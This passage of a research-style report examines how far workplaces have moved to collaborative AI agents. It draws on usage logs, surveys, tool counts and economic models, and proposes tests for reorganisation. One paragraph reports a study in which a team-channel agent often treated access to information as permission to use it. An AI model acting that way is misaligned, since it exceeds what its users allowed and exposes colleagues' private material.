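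OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20 percent of their text, and within another month about 75 percent. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time, and its staff can use Codex without limits. Johnston and colleagues argue that the model's ability can't be the only factor, because people use Codex differently even where the same model is available. They think access to files, managers' expectations and arrangements for checking work explain much of the difference. That is plausible, though OpenAI's staff also have unusual reasons to use a product their company makes.

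### Longer tasks and parallel agents

Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of active individual users who made at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4 percent in December 2025 to 70.2 percent in May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1 to 25.6 percent.

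These figures count anyone who made at least one such request in the month, so someone who made only one counts the same as someone who made one every day. They come from a sample of 0.1 percent of individual users, all of whom had let OpenAI train on their data, and OpenAI describes the thresholds as directional rather than exact. The classifier estimated the size of each request, whether or not Codex completed it. People tended to start a conversation with their largest request and follow it with narrower ones.

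The researchers measured parallel use by counting tasks that ran in separate conversations and overlapped by at least 30 seconds. About two thirds of organisational users never ran two tasks at once that week, and most of the others never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's staff, 28.6 percent ran five or more at once at some point.

OpenAI's report from 2 June gives a higher figure, with roughly half of Codex users running tasks in parallel at some point during the day, up from less than a third in mid-April. In the paper, only about a third of outside users did so in a whole week, even though a week offers more opportunities than a day. The report doesn't define a parallel task, so it may have counted shorter overlaps or a different set of users. The paper's figure is safer to rely on because the paper explains how the tasks were counted.

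Johnston and colleagues did not measure whether agents passed messages or files to each other, so even five agents running at once may be working separately, like the parallel copies in the clinic's supplier review.

Running times differed just as widely. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee using Codex ran agents for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent time a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. The typical outside user ran agents only occasionally. These totals include gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses, so they count some time spent waiting for other programs.

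The share of weekly Codex users who had used a skill, or set of saved instructions, in the past week rose from 5.4 percent on 1 March to 26.6 percent by 11 June. Some had written down how their team prepares a report. Others had only used a skill that comes with Codex, such as image generation, which is weak evidence that they had changed how they work.

### Office work and web research

Codex's logs skew toward programming partly because Codex began as a programming tool. The same is true of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reported that the average user spent 20 hours a week with the tool.

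The Decoder reported on an analysis of Anthropic's logs from 1.2 million sessions of Cowork, its office agent, in May 2026. About half the use was business operations and text work. People asked for reports, checklists and presentations, but seldom for software, since developers tend to use Claude Code. The sessions came from more than 600,000 organisations, or about two sessions each, so the sample shows that Cowork had spread widely, but not how much any organisation relied on it.

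In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared two products from Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Search is a chatbot that answers questions, and Computer is an agent that carries out tasks. AiNews describes the researchers as coming from Perplexity and Harvard Business School. They used 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same person typed almost identical opening requests into both products. Computer worked by itself for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search.

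The paper estimates that Computer cut the time for a task from 269 to 36 minutes, or 87 percent, and the cost by 94 percent. The researchers assumed a human time for each action the agent took, and 10 minutes for a person to instruct and check the agent, rather than timing users. Yang, the lead author, writes in a summary titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* that Computer would still be faster if the assumed human times were up to seven times too long. Yang recommends treating the results as rough orders of magnitude.

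A more useful measure of connected AI is the share of sessions that used a connector, which was only 7.9 percent for Computer and 1.8 percent for Search. Even early adopters of an agent built to work across applications therefore seldom used it that way, though the Computer sessions that did use connectors used them heavily, averaging 15 calls each. The true share of connected sessions may be higher, because an agent can also reach other programs through a browser. The matching may also lower the figure, since few people would ask a search engine to update their company's accounts.

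Computer stopped to ask its user something in 38 percent of sessions, most often for approval. Users interrupted 3.7 percent of Computer sessions and 3.4 percent of Search sessions. Yang interprets this as a sign that users trusted Computer to finish, though some may have been away from their desks.

### What people publish and download for agents

Tool counts avoid the bias of data from a single product. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 tools dated November 2024 to February 2026 on 19,388 public MCP servers, which connect agents to other software. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford.

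Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together accounted for 18 percent of the tools but only 5 percent of the downloads.

Stein also sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read information, reason about it, or act on something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Tools that act rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads in 16 months. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. Most of the tools that act support work with moderate stakes, such as administering computer systems, though the number of public servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

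Stein uses downloads to estimate use, but repeat installations inflate them, as they do for MCP's developer kits. Downloads also don't show how often a server is used, since an agent may call an installed server's tools a thousand times or never. Someone at the clinic who adds a ready-made connector to Claude may use it all day without adding to the download count. Stein could match download records to only 3,854 of the servers, and suggests that the figures may mostly reflect what developers try out.

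The reported growth of tools that act also depends on the assumption that each installation of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. If a calendar server has eight tools that change appointments and two that read them, a person who installs it only to check the week's meetings adds eight uses to the count for tools that act and two to the count for tools that read.

Stein partly checked the downloads against Smithery, a registry that records some use. IT tools made up 80 percent of use there and 90 percent of downloads elsewhere, so downloads seem to overstate the share of software work only moderately, at least among people who find tools on such registries.

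Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, studied the instructions that people write for agents. The researchers, from KAIST in South Korea, began with 3.8 million skill files published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They removed duplicates and files that were unreadable, not in English or unrelated to work, which left 887,568. They then used a language model to compare each skill's description with about 18,000 task descriptions from a US government database of occupations.

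The model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each task in an occupation, Lee and colleagues averaged its similarity to all 887,568 skills. They then averaged across the tasks, giving more weight to the important ones:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here, s is a task's average similarity to the skills, and w is its importance, with the weights adding up to 1. Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, followed by software testers at 0.187 and management analysts at 0.185. Oral surgeons scored lowest, at 0.041, and general dentists scored 0.063. The scores allow comparisons between occupations but are not percentages, so 0.191 doesn't mean programmers have delegated 19 percent of their work.

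Lee and colleagues regard a skill file as evidence that someone has committed a task to AI, which takes more deliberate effort than typing a question into a chatbot. That is reasonable for the person who wrote the file, but a programmer can publish a skill for management analysis that no management analyst ever runs. Companies are also unlikely to post their most valuable instructions on a public site. The clinic's purchasing skill would not raise the dentists' score either, because buying gloves is closer to a clerk's job.

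The rankings also match recorded use poorly. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings of occupations and 0 means no relationship, the scores had a correlation of 0.56 with an estimate of which jobs AI could learn to do, but only 0.26 with actual use of Claude. The researchers suggest that people build agents only where the technology is reliable, but will try a chatbot on anything. A job may also score high because its tasks are easy to describe in the language of skill files. Industrial production managers scored 0.171, almost as high as software developers at 0.175, and it would be surprising if they delegated nearly as much to agents.

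Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, better-paid ones scored higher, but among those that require at least a master's degree, better-paid ones scored lower, even after the researchers accounted for what AI tools could handle. Lee and colleagues suggest that the better-paid professional work may be harder to specify in advance, or that professionals may use their discretion over how quickly to make it routine.

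### Inside the systems that companies had deployed by late 2025

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners about how their systems work. Of those surveyed, 86 described a system that was in production or on trial with real users. The researchers came from the University of California, Berkeley, two other universities, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and received gifts from companies including Google, Amazon and Accenture.

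In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, the agent followed a structured workflow that people had designed. One system, for example, helped clinicians obtain approval from insurers. It looked up the patient's coverage, reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, and then identified risks. The agent worked out how to complete each step but could not change their order. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, in an isolated environment with automatic checks.

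In the survey, 68 percent of systems took at most 10 steps before a person stepped in, and 47 percent took fewer than five. The clinic's glove order, with its six calls, would fit within the first limit but not the second. Teams set such limits because reliability was their main difficulty. In five of the 20 cases, they also struggled to fit the agent into older systems, whose security and compliance rules restricted what it could do or where they could use it.

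About half of the systems (52 percent) mainly served a company's own employees, 40 percent served customers and 8 percent served other software. Since 67 practitioners answered this question, 8 percent is about five systems, and even fewer may have mainly served other agents, because not all software is an agent. The 8 percent doesn't measure how common multi-agent systems were, since a system that serves people can contain several agents. Using more than one model, as 59 percent of systems did, doesn't necessarily make a system multi-agent. A voice assistant, for example, may need one model to produce speech and another to work out the answer.

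The study's main weakness is its age. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. The models that led the office-work tests in 2026 all came out later. A team that stopped its agent after 10 steps because errors accumulated might now allow 50. Other limits depend less on the model. A company that wants an employee to answer for every insurance claim will keep the approval step even if the agent becomes more accurate. Pan and colleagues expect that human oversight may last as a deliberate choice. They also warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates, because they recruited many participants through their own networks and Berkeley events.

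They say they are now auditing deployed systems directly, which would avoid relying on builders' reports, but they have not announced results. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a November survey of the field, still cites the original study. The closest to an update is *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026), which reviews 234 conference talks by people who build agents. It covers how teams move from experiments to production, but conference speakers have more reason to present a system that works than one their company abandoned. Neither paper can therefore show how many companies have relaxed the limits of 2025.

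### What executives report

Deloitte (2026) gives the most direct figure for multi-agent use, but it is the weakest kind of evidence, and Deloitte sells consulting on AI. The company announced in August that just 15 percent of organisations in its survey had "scaled orchestrated, cross-functional multi-agent adoption". Another 43 percent were expanding agents across departments, and 42 percent were still testing a few agents or had a few in use.

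Deloitte surveyed 501 senior managers and executives in the United States between April and June 2026. All of them worked on their organisation's plans for agents, and every organisation had at least begun a pilot. The 15 percent is therefore a share of only the companies that had started. If half of American companies had reached the pilot stage, for example, it would equal 7.5 percent of all companies.

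Sixty-five percent of respondents agreed that their organisation was transforming its people, processes and technology together, but only 5 percent called its business processes highly prepared for agents. Even among organisations that had adopted agents at scale, only 46 percent considered their processes prepared. Many had added agents to existing ways of working. Scaled use was most common in lower-risk, repeatable work in areas such as customer service, IT and engineering.

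A quarter of respondents expected most of their agents to coordinate with each other across departments within two years, and 58 percent expected it within four.

The headline finding of Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* is that more than half of businesses are deploying agents with multi-step workflows. This needn't contradict Pan and colleagues. The insurance system they describe has several steps, even though people fixed their order in advance, and a company can deploy a system like that without having two agents that communicate.

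### How the figures fit together

| Source and period | What it counts | Result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues, 28 days to June 2026 | Organisational users of ChatGPT or Codex | 17.3% used Codex | One company's products |
| Johnston and colleagues, one week in June 2026 | Organisational users of Codex | About 33% ran agents in parallel | The agents may not have communicated |
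| Yang and colleagues, February to May 2026 | Sessions with Perplexity's Computer | 7.9% used a connector | Early adopters; leaves out access through a browser |
| Stein, February 2026 | Downloads of public agent tools | 65% were tools that act | An installation may lead to no use or to constant use |
| Lee and colleagues, July 2026 | Skill files on GitHub | Programmers' tasks matched best | Nobody knows who runs the files |
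| Pan and colleagues, April to November 2025 | Deployed systems | 68% took at most 10 steps; 8% mainly served other software | Older models; small sample |
| Deloitte, April to June 2026 | US organisations at least piloting agents | 15% used coordinated agents at scale | Executives judged their own companies |
| Anthropic, 2026 report | Businesses | More than half used multi-step workflows | People may have fixed the steps in advance |

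None of these sources measures fully integrated use. Connector calls come closest, but they include cases where an agent only searches someone's email and changes nothing.

Estimates of software's share of agent use also differ, largely because the sources count different things. Software work accounts for 90 percent of the downloads in Stein's data, while finance and corporate services each appear almost as often as technology among the systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed. Developers install tools themselves and may do so repeatedly, whereas a bank's agent counts as one system whether it serves ten employees or ten thousand. Software was probably still the largest single use of agents in the first half of 2026, but nobody has a reliable figure for its share across all products.

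The same company can fit both the figures for individual people and those for whole organisations. Suppose 1,000 of its employees use ChatGPT or Codex. At the average rates for June, 173 would use Codex in a month and the other 827 would use only ChatGPT. No more than about 56 would run two agents at once in a given week. If the company had also linked several agents in customer service and IT, its head of technology could still truthfully put it among Deloitte's 15 percent.

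## What would count as a transition to collaborative AI

Disagreements about whether a company has moved to collaborative AI often continue after both sides accept the facts, because each side means something different by a transition. For example, a company with 173 Codex users and a few linked agents in customer service could tell its shareholders that it has made the transition, while a critic could look at the same figures and say that hardly anything has changed.

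### Three thresholds

The lowest threshold is capability, meaning a system can do the work under stated conditions. The next is reliance, meaning organisations use the system routinely and would have trouble without it. The highest is reorganisation, meaning organisations have changed job duties, handovers or approval rules because of the system.

At the dental clinic, the agent is capable if it orders the right gloves in a trial. The clinic relies on the agent once nobody else orders supplies and the shelves would run low without it. The clinic has reorganised if the manager has merged the purchasing clerk's job with the receptionist's and asks suppliers to send quotes in a format the agent can read.

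Organisations can cross these thresholds together or stop partway. *Beyond Copy and Paste* (Wharton Generative AI Labs, 2026) drew on 20 interviews at video game studios and found the most dramatic results at those built around AI from the start. These studios had no older arrangement to undo, and they kept their designs and procedures in plain text files that both people and models could read. Other studios used what the paper calls "Copy-and-Paste AI", in which staff carried text to and from a chat window. These studios had come to rely on AI, and AI-generated meeting notes became part of their standard procedures, but AI was still an isolated tool and they had not reorganised around it.

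A transition to collaborative AI can be judged by what AI systems can do or by how far organisations have reorganised, and these two thresholds can give opposite answers. In March 2026, Mollick's *The Shape of the Thing* described a new era in which people manage AI systems that complete hours of work in minutes, but it also held that remarkably little had changed in most organisations.

Optimists and sceptics can also draw on the same survey. ITWeb's *AI's productivity paradox* cites research on nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, in which 69 percent of businesses were using AI and 89 percent reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years.

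### Seven tests

No accepted standard exists for deciding whether a transition has happened. The seven tests in this table are original to this report and are based on how systems succeeded and failed in the studies already described.

| Test | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Work in independently owned systems | Share of jobs in which the system correctly reads and changes records in programs that different companies make or control |
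| Changing the plan when a dependency changes | After a tester changes one fact midway, share of the affected steps and people that the system deals with unprompted |
| Continuity across days and people | After a pause of several days and a change of staff, number of facts that someone has to supply again |
| Acting for a group and respecting who may decide | Share of conflicting requests that the system settles according to the group's own rules |
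| Traceable influence on important decisions | Number of decisions that changed after people saw the AI's analysis, according to records made before and after |
| Results without a check at every step | Steps completed per human check, alongside the errors that people find later |
| Use beyond software firms | Share of organisations in each sector whose systems pass the other tests in ordinary work |

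An agent could do well on some of these measures without being useful. One that takes every question to the manager will never obey someone without authority, but it will waste the manager's time. The group test therefore has to count unnecessary questions as well as wrongly obeyed orders. An agent could also run a hundred steps without a check and buy the wrong gloves, so the number of steps means little without the number of later errors.

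The test on important decisions differs from the others because a system can collaborate well without influencing important decisions. It belongs here because the popular claim about AI includes help with higher-level decisions. A reader interested only in collaboration could leave it out.

The same tests can serve all three thresholds. A controlled trial measures capability, and a month of ordinary work measures reliance. To detect reorganisation, a researcher would compare job descriptions, handovers and approval rules from before and after the system arrived. The pass mark is a matter of judgement, but a reasonable one is how well people did the same work before. Requiring perfection would be unfair, because people also make mistakes, such as forgetting to warn a colleague about a late delivery.

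### Five hard cases

| Case | Tests it can pass | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot with a calendar connector | None in full, though it does remove some copying | It reaches one outside program and waits for its user |
| A scripted process with a model inside | Independently owned systems, few checks, use beyond software firms | It can't change its own plan |
| One person directing ten agents | Independently owned systems, changing the plan, few checks | The agents act for one person and may stop when that person is away |
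| An AI in a team channel | Continuity across days and people | It often misjudges who may decide |
| Agents of two companies negotiating | Independently owned systems, changing the plan | Neither agent acts for both sides |

If the chatbot finds a free hour and books a meeting, it saves its user a minute. But if a colleague falls ill the next day, the meeting stays in the calendar until someone asks the chatbot to move it. A version that monitored the calendar and rearranged meetings for five people would be much closer to collaborating, even though it used the same connector.

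A scripted process can be very elaborate. Some of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues examined had more than 20 subtasks, all configured in advance. If an insurer reorganised its whole claims department around such a process, that would be a real transition in how it works, but towards more automation rather than collaborative AI, because the process would adjust only to needs that a programmer had foreseen.

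The person with ten agents is harder to classify. Johnston and colleagues report that more than a tenth of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. The agents may coordinate closely with each other, and the person's own job may have changed completely. A simple check is to have a colleague take over while that person is on holiday. If the colleague can't tell what the agents have done or why, the company doesn't have a shared system, even if the person is very productive.

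An AI in a team channel serves several people by design, but the Google study of Team Agent showed how often such an agent can treat access to information as permission to use it. Qadri and colleagues mention one partial remedy, a "#NoAgent" tag that teams could add to any message, document or bug report to stop the agent from reading it. The tag works only if people know beforehand what they want to keep private, and it doesn't help an agent decide which of two colleagues has the final say.

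The shop's agent and the courier's agent could settle thousands of claims like the broken lamp each day, and both companies could close their claims departments, without either agent ever helping the other. In May, Gartner (2026) advised supply chain planners that negotiation between companies was a poor use for agents before 2027. This advice was about risk and doesn't imply that such agents will be ready in January 2027.

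### The argument from leading firms

The case that a transition is under way rests on three premises:

1. People are delegating more work to agents, and in larger pieces.
2. Leading firms delegate so much mainly because agents are useful, and not because those firms are unusual.
3. Other firms will come to work under similar conditions.

If all three are true, the leading firms show what most others will do later.

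The first premise is well supported, at least for products with public usage data, such as Codex. But people can delegate far more than before and still work alone, so growth in use is better evidence of reliance than of collaboration.

The second and third premises are less secure. Johnston and colleagues state that OpenAI's staff are not representative of workers at a typical organisation today, but suggest that they may show what use will look like once there are minimal obstacles to adoption. The disagreement is therefore over whether the obstacles elsewhere are temporary. Prices may fall and employees will gain experience, but a hospital that requires a doctor's signature may want to keep that requirement however good the agents become.

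Easy access also doesn't guarantee that work will change. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment by Dillon and colleagues that gave workers an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that the amount or mix of their tasks changed. The tool was an assistant, so the result is only weak evidence about agents that carry out whole jobs.

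Supporters of the argument can reply that leaders' methods do spread, especially when the leaders promote them. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, note that Henry Ford publicised the engineering of his assembly line, which other manufacturers adopted quickly in the 1920s. AI companies have an even stronger reason to publicise their methods, because they sell the tools. But Ford's methods spread among factories, where the work was similar to his. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's engineers are a better guide to other software firms than to dental clinics.

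### "A single-player technology"

Ethan Mollick argues the opposite in the December 2026 issue of One Useful Thing. He says organisations exist to achieve more than their members could separately, but AI companies have built systems for one person working with one AI or directing many agents. A company that gives 10,000 people a powerful AI therefore has 10,000 private accounts and, in his view, no organisational advantage.

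The alternative is often called "multiplayer" AI, and he and Lilach Mollick divide it into four kinds:

| | Keeps the organisation's structure | Changes it deeply |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes part in the work | AI as a teammate | Dark and twilight factories |
| People work through AI as shared infrastructure | Shared skills | An organisational operating system |

Mollick uses Claude Tag as his example of an AI teammate. He worries partly about the loyalty of such teammates, since workers may wonder whether the AI serves them, their boss or its maker. He compares bringing a personal AI to a meeting with bringing a lawyer, and prefers an AI that belongs to the team and has a role its members have agreed on.

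With shared skills, everyone's AI draws on the same collection of instructions, so the person using a skill need not understand every part of the work. Somebody has to maintain the collection, and Mollick has seen companies manage it too loosely or too strictly. One has thousands of skills in its repository, and another has a council that meets a few times a quarter and must approve each skill. He cites research in which models struggled to find a few helpful skills among many useless ones.

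The two remaining kinds would change the organisation itself. In manufacturing, a dark factory runs without workers and so needs no lights. The office equivalent would be a process that AI carries out with few or no people. An organisational operating system would be the shared software that a restructured company used to do its work.

Mollick's conclusion that there is no organisational advantage is too strong. If 10,000 employees each saved an hour a week, their company would gain the equivalent of 250 full-time workers, even if none of them shared anything. Jan van Niekerk of the technology company Netsurit argues in ITWeb's *Bloody agents* that saved hours are worth nothing until someone decides how to use them. That is a good reason to measure what happens to the hours, but the gain is still possible.

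Mollick's own examples also suggest that single-player AI can force organisations to change. Executives have told him of teams of two or three people who became ten to a hundred times more productive and finished projects that had previously taken dozens of people. These teams then clashed with the legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments. The productivity figures are anecdotal, and people tend to overestimate such gains. But if three people can do a department's work, the company has to decide what the department is for, even if those three people's agents never interact with anyone else.

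Another newsletter writer, fdaudens, in *AI is becoming multiplayer*, sees a recent wave of workplace products as a move from individual chats to shared work. The two writers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the new products show that companies are trying to build multiplayer AI, while Mollick's complaint is that organisations don't yet benefit from it. He expects AI companies to solve some of the problems with AI teammates soon, so his argument is about the situation in late 2026, not a permanent limit.

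### Is the agentic enterprise still a theory?

IBM's *What is an agentic enterprise?* defines an agentic enterprise as a company that integrates agents across every business function. IBM considers such a company more a theoretical concept than an operational reality. It says agents often remain confined to narrow uses or test environments, and cites a Harvard Business Review finding that only 6 percent of organisations fully trust agents to run core processes from start to finish.

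IBM's argument depends heavily on the word "every". A hospital that had reorganised its billing, purchasing and appointments around agents would still fail IBM's test if its legal department had none. The 6 percent figure uses a similarly strict standard, because a company can rely on an agent it trusts only partly, as it does with most new employees. Reorganisation could therefore already have begun, even though IBM's evidence shows that it is far from complete.

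IBM also says the situation is changing quickly, but it sells software and consulting to companies that want to become agentic, so it benefits if customers believe they are behind and can catch up. Its description of narrow, heavily supervised uses is still credible because it agrees with what Pan and colleagues learned from the engineers who build the systems.

### Older automation under a new name

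Sceptics also argue that much of the apparent change is relabelling. Companies have used scripts to move data and pay invoices for decades. If vendors now call the same products agents, a count of agents will rise even if nobody works differently.

There is good evidence of such "agent washing". Gartner (2025) estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agents were genuine, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025). In September 2026, IT Brew's *How to define an AI agent* described apps with scripted workflows that were wrongly marketed as agents.

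The structured workflows that Pan and colleagues found in most of their cases are weaker evidence for the sceptics' objection than they seem, because a workflow that includes a language model can interpret a loosely worded insurance claim, which a traditional script cannot. IBM places scripts and agents on a continuum and gives the example of payroll software, which pays everyone on time but may need a person to make an urgent mid-month correction. This example suggests that buyers can tell a renamed script from something new by giving the product a case its designers didn't foresee and seeing whether it handles the case sensibly, asks for help or stops.

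The objection seriously weakens both vendors' counts and surveys that let executives decide what an agent is. It weakens usage logs much less, because they don't depend on what the product is called. In any case, the label is a poor guide to how much an organisation has changed, since a renamed script can transform an accounts department and a highly capable agent may go unused.

### What happened when factories got electricity

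People who expect large gains from reorganisation often point to electricity. The comparison comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), which tried to explain why heavy investment in computers had brought disappointing productivity growth. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) recounts that around 1900, about two decades after the first power stations, electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach half until about 1920.

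In older factories, a steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Many owners who bought electric motors kept this arrangement and used each motor to turn a shaft for a group of machines, so their factories worked much as before.

The larger change was to give each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials no longer travelled back and forth. They could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, because the walls didn't have to support heavy shafts. They could also stop one section for repairs without stopping the rest. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites an estimate that energy was only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, while moving materials took over 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill.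 Cheaper power alone therefore could not have saved as much as a better layout.

David attributed the delay to owners having no reason to scrap factories that still worked. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind of plant for many industries. David and Wright report that for about three decades, manufacturing output grew by less than 1 percent a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, the rate was over 5 percent.

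On this view, most companies today resemble the factory with a new motor and the old shafts. ITWeb gives the example of a management report that takes two hours to prepare with AI instead of four. If the company keeps the same report, approvals and meetings, it may gain little from the two hours saved.

The comparison simplifies the history. David and Wright give a second cause for the growth of the 1920s, the end of mass immigration from Europe and a sharp rise in industrial wages, and argue that the two causes reinforced each other. Damron studied individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and found that those that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Lack of money or distance from a power source held many others back. Factories owned by corporations were more likely to electrify than those owned by individuals or partnerships,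 and being near a hydropower plant helped only within about 30 kilometres. So some of the delay came from waiting for finance and power lines rather than from a failure to redesign.

Software is much easier to rearrange than a factory, which is a strong reason to expect a shorter delay than the one David described. A company can reorder the steps of a digital process in an afternoon, try the new order on ten cases and change it back, without waiting for a building to wear out.

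But companies have to change more than their software. They may also need to renegotiate jobs, decide who answers for an agent's mistakes and satisfy a regulator. Sometimes the obstacle is that nobody knows how the current process works. Van Niekerk lists signs that a process isn't ready for an agent, including staff who contradict each other when they describe it and crucial knowledge kept only in somebody's head or inbox. The video game studios built around AI had neither problem, just as the owner of a new factory in the 1920s had no old shafts to remove.

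### Chains of adjacent steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, offer a more precise account of why the arrangement of work matters. In their economic model, a person can do a step by hand or give it to AI and check the result. The firm can also let AI do several consecutive steps as a chain, with a person checking only the last. If the AI fails anywhere in the chain, the person has it start again. The expected human time is:

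t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here, t is the time needed to instruct the AI and check the final output once, and each q is the chance that the AI succeeds at one of the n steps.

In one of their examples, which works equally well in minutes, a job has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to instruct and check AI once | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
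| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two are quicker by hand and the third is quicker with AI, and the total is 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three as a chain, the expected time is 15.6 minutes. The chain succeeds about one time in four, but each failed attempt takes only four minutes of a person's time. The firm therefore gives AI the second step, even though AI usually fails at it, because having a person do that step would break the chain.

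The order of the steps also matters. Suppose a job includes two steps that each take 8 minutes by hand and 6 minutes to check. AI succeeds at each step 70 percent of the time and tries again whenever a check fails. If the steps are separated, each takes an expected 8.6 minutes with AI, so a person should do both. If one directly follows the other, AI can do both before a person checks the final result, which takes an expected 12.2 minutes instead of 16 by hand. Two firms with the same tasks and the same AI could therefore use it very differently if they order the steps differently.

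The model also predicts sudden changes. As AI improves, a firm may change nothing for a long time and then find that a longer chain has become worthwhile. Slow reorganisation today is therefore weak evidence that reorganisation will stay slow. The model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower, because AI lowers the skill a broad job requires but also makes it easier to divide work among several people.

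These results depend on the assumption that the final check catches every failure and a new attempt does no harm. That assumption suits a report that a manager reads before anyone else sees it, but not the clinic's purchase, where a second attempt could duplicate the order and the final check could miss a wrong price.

Demirer and colleagues compared the model with data on which occupational tasks people did with Claude. A language model had ordered the tasks within each occupation. The average chain was 1.45 tasks long, which is short but longer than chance would produce. After the researchers allowed for differences between occupations or types of task, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one next to it. In a separate set of business processes whose order practitioners had recorded, companies used AI less where the steps suitable for it were scattered,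 but the occupational data did not clearly show this.

The data on Claude's use come from research published in early 2025, before most of today's agents existed, so chains are probably longer now. Demirer and colleagues also say that too little time has passed for redesigned jobs to appear in their data. They cite a field experiment by Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) to support the view that new technology raises productivity mainly when organisations change with it. The startups in the experiment had the same AI tools and training, and differed only in what their founders learned about reorganising production.

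### Whether "stage" is the right word

Organisations are adopting AI at different rates, so calling collaborative AI a stage can be misleading. The term suggests that they will move into it at roughly the same time and not go back. Van Niekerk describes four stages: personal AI, workflow AI, process AI and "AI-native" companies. Van Niekerk places most South African companies in the first and says that more firms in the United States, Britain and parts of the Gulf have reached the third. Even within one country, banks have deployed agents first for credit decisions and fraud monitoring, where the rules are already written down.

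Companies can also go backward. A clinic that dropped its purchasing agent after two bad orders, for example, would have left the supposed collaborative stage. Gartner predicted in 2025 that firms would cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027.

The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished between growth like yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise evenly, and growth like mushrooms, which come up here and there for many separate reasons. David and Wright show that American manufacturing had yeast-like growth in the 1920s, when productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. That decade could fairly be called a stage in the history of manufacturing, but not of farming, since only a tenth of American farms had electricity by 1930.

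So far, agents have spread unevenly, taking hold in some areas of work and not others. It is more accurate to say which threshold a kind of work has crossed in a given sector, for example that software firms rely on agents to write code, than to assign the whole economy to a stage. The word "transition" could become appropriate later. Researchers could run the seven tests in each major sector every year and count how many sectors had improved, as David and Wright counted industries.
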